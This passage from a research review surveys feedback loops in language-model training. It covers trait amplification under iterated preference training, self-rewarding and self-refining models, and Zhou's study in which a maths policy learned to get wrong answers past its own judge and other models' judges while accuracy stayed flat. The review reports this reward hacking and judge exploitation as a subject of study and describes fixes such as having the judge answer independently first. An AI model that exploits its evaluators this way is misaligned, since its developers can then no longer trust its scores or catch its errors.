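A simplified calculation shows why it matters whether each round of training continues from the latest model or restarts from the original. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the original model's answers and 20% of the answers from the first model to show it more often. Its odds have risen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. Ideal training on these comparisons, with a penalty weight of 1, multiplies the odds by that same factor. If training continues from the latest model, the trait reaches 36%. Its odds are then about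 5 times the original odds, so the next round multiplies them by about 5 and the trait reaches 74%. Another round brings it to 99%. If training restarts from the original each time, multiplying the original odds by 2.25 only brings the trait back to 20%.

Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a large amount of data and a learning rate that never decreased, and even there growth stopped after the second round. In the simplified calculation, a weaker penalty would allow growth despite restarts, so it makes sense that the exception came from unusually heavy training.

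Restarting may not fully explain the result. The penalty was based on each model's distance from the checkpoint where that round began, so continuing from the last model also reset the penalty. Researchers could separate the two effects by continuing from the last model while measuring the distance from the original model.

In this loop, a rule determined which answers were preferred, and no judge read them. Roe and colleagues intended the rule to represent users who consistently prefer the most recent model. It works like a hen that always prefers a tail longer than her ancestors' tails, because the answers it favours change with the policy. The experiment shows that such a preference can drive escalation, but not whether users or reward models have one. Hahm and colleagues' reward model stopped increasing the use of the word it favoured once the word was everywhere, which suggests that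 not all of them do.

### Incoherence as a brake

Loss of coherence could limit a trait in a language model, as harm to survival limits an ornament in an animal. When Roe and colleagues' imitation loops did amplify a trait, the answers usually got worse. One model scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism by the final rounds, but its answers were by then mostly lucky emojis.

In these loops, however, nothing automatically penalized incoherence, because each model learned from whatever its predecessor produced. Stopping it depends on a developer who tests the model and refuses to continue, or on a judge that marks down bad writing. Either would probably catch a model that answers in emojis.

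A trait is more worrying when it grows while the answers stay readable. Under continued preference training, coherence scores often stayed high as the trait grew. The damage was easier to see in the sentences, which became very short and repetitive. The models' range of likely continuations widened at first and narrowed only in the runs where coherence broke down. A developer who relied on a single coherence score could therefore miss much of the change.

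### One model in both roles

In a *self-rewarding* loop, a language model answers prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the results. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) criticised an early version for training the model to answer but not to judge. It added a step in which the model evaluates its own judgments and learns from those evaluations. Afterwards, the model's judgments agreed more closely with those of people and of GPT-4.

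However, training on AI feedback can make answers much longer, and the method needed an extra control on length to work. A judge can therefore become more accurate overall while the training loop still needs a separate correction for one of the judge's quirks.

Bias can also grow in such a loop without any training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six language models revise their own answers using their own feedback. The text became more fluent, but the models increasingly overrated it. The problem was smaller with larger models and with accurate feedback from outside. Revising an answer doesn't change a model's weights, so the growth in bias is best explained by answers moving towards what the model already overrated, which can happen without self-preference itself getting stronger.

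Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the clearest measurements. Zhou trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the solution. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A separate program checked the final answers against the correct ones, but neither the model nor the training process used the results.

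After two rounds, the share of answers that passed the model's own judgment had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had stayed near 0.20. Results were similar in a five-round version, where the pass rate held near 0.9. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose slightly.

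The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from two kinds of mistake:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

The gap can therefore never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou deliberately kept that share high by having the model answer without its usual reasoning. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was about 0.84 and the gap was only about 0.09. So the main result is close to a worst case, and applies to models working on problems they mostly get wrong.

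Because the model judged itself, its standards could have slipped during training. To check this, Zhou kept a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers early in training and 89% later. Since the frozen judge could not change, the rise suggests that the policy learned to exploit its weaknesses. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the later wrong answers: the rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Testing whether the judge's standards also slipped would require having the trained model re-mark the original answers.

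Adding more judges did not solve the problem. When Zhou rewarded only answers that three judges from different model families all accepted, the policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often than before.

The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A judge that has independently committed to an answer will accept a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems, so it should make a matching mistake at most about 7% of the time.

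Zhou also trained the model with a stricter version of the reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the exploitation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

The fix needs a capable judge. On programming problems, having the judge write its own solution first narrowed the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters but widened it for one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The fix also needs answers that a judge can match exactly. On a question of style, a judge that first wrote its own answer might favour answers that resembled it, which would bring back self-preference.

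Chance affects whether a policy finds the judge's weakness. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs and not in the other two. A single run without a significant rise is therefore weak evidence that a loop is safe.

### The loops compared

In the table, "coupling" means anything that makes the judge's next version depend on the policy's outputs, and "correction" means anything that limits drift in the policy or the judge. The last column shows whether researchers measured the judge's preferences separately from the policy's behaviour.

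| Loop | Coupling | Correction | Outcome | Judge's taste measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on picked images (Ferbach and colleagues) | None | Real images in some runs | One class took over; real images kept classes balanced | Fixed by design |
| Retraining on picked images while taste drifts (Wei and colleagues) | Positive, by assumption | Real images in some runs | The initially preferred class took over; 90% real images prevented it | Yes, in simulated users |
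| Judge refitted to fresh labels (Wolf and colleagues) | Policy supplies the answers to label | Labeller with a fixed taste | Overoptimisation shrank but remained | Overall, but not for single features |
| Judge refitted while a word accompanies quality (Hahm and colleagues) | Positive at first, then weaker | Labeller who did not favour the word | Word spread in early rounds, much less by the fifth | Directly in the first round |
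| Judge refitted to labels from a frozen model (Gauthier and colleagues) | Policy supplies the answers to label | Fixed labels, plus a penalty on overrated answers | Penalty improved answers | Score changes used to steer training |
| Imitation of the previous model (Roe and colleagues) | No judge | Restart from the original | Traits mostly persisted or faded | No judge |
| Preference training that favours the latest model (Roe and colleagues) | Complete, by rule | Restart in some runs | Traits grew; restarts mostly stopped this | Rule fixed by design |
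| Model trained to answer and to judge (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | Shared weights | Control on length | Answers and judging improved | Overall agreement with people |
| Model revising its own answers (Xu and colleagues) | None, since weights stay fixed | Outside feedback in some runs | Overrating grew; accurate feedback reduced it | Bias towards own answers, as they changed |
| Model as solver and judge (Zhou) | Shared weights | Independent answer in some runs | Pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat; independent answers prevented this | Frozen copy tested on new answers |
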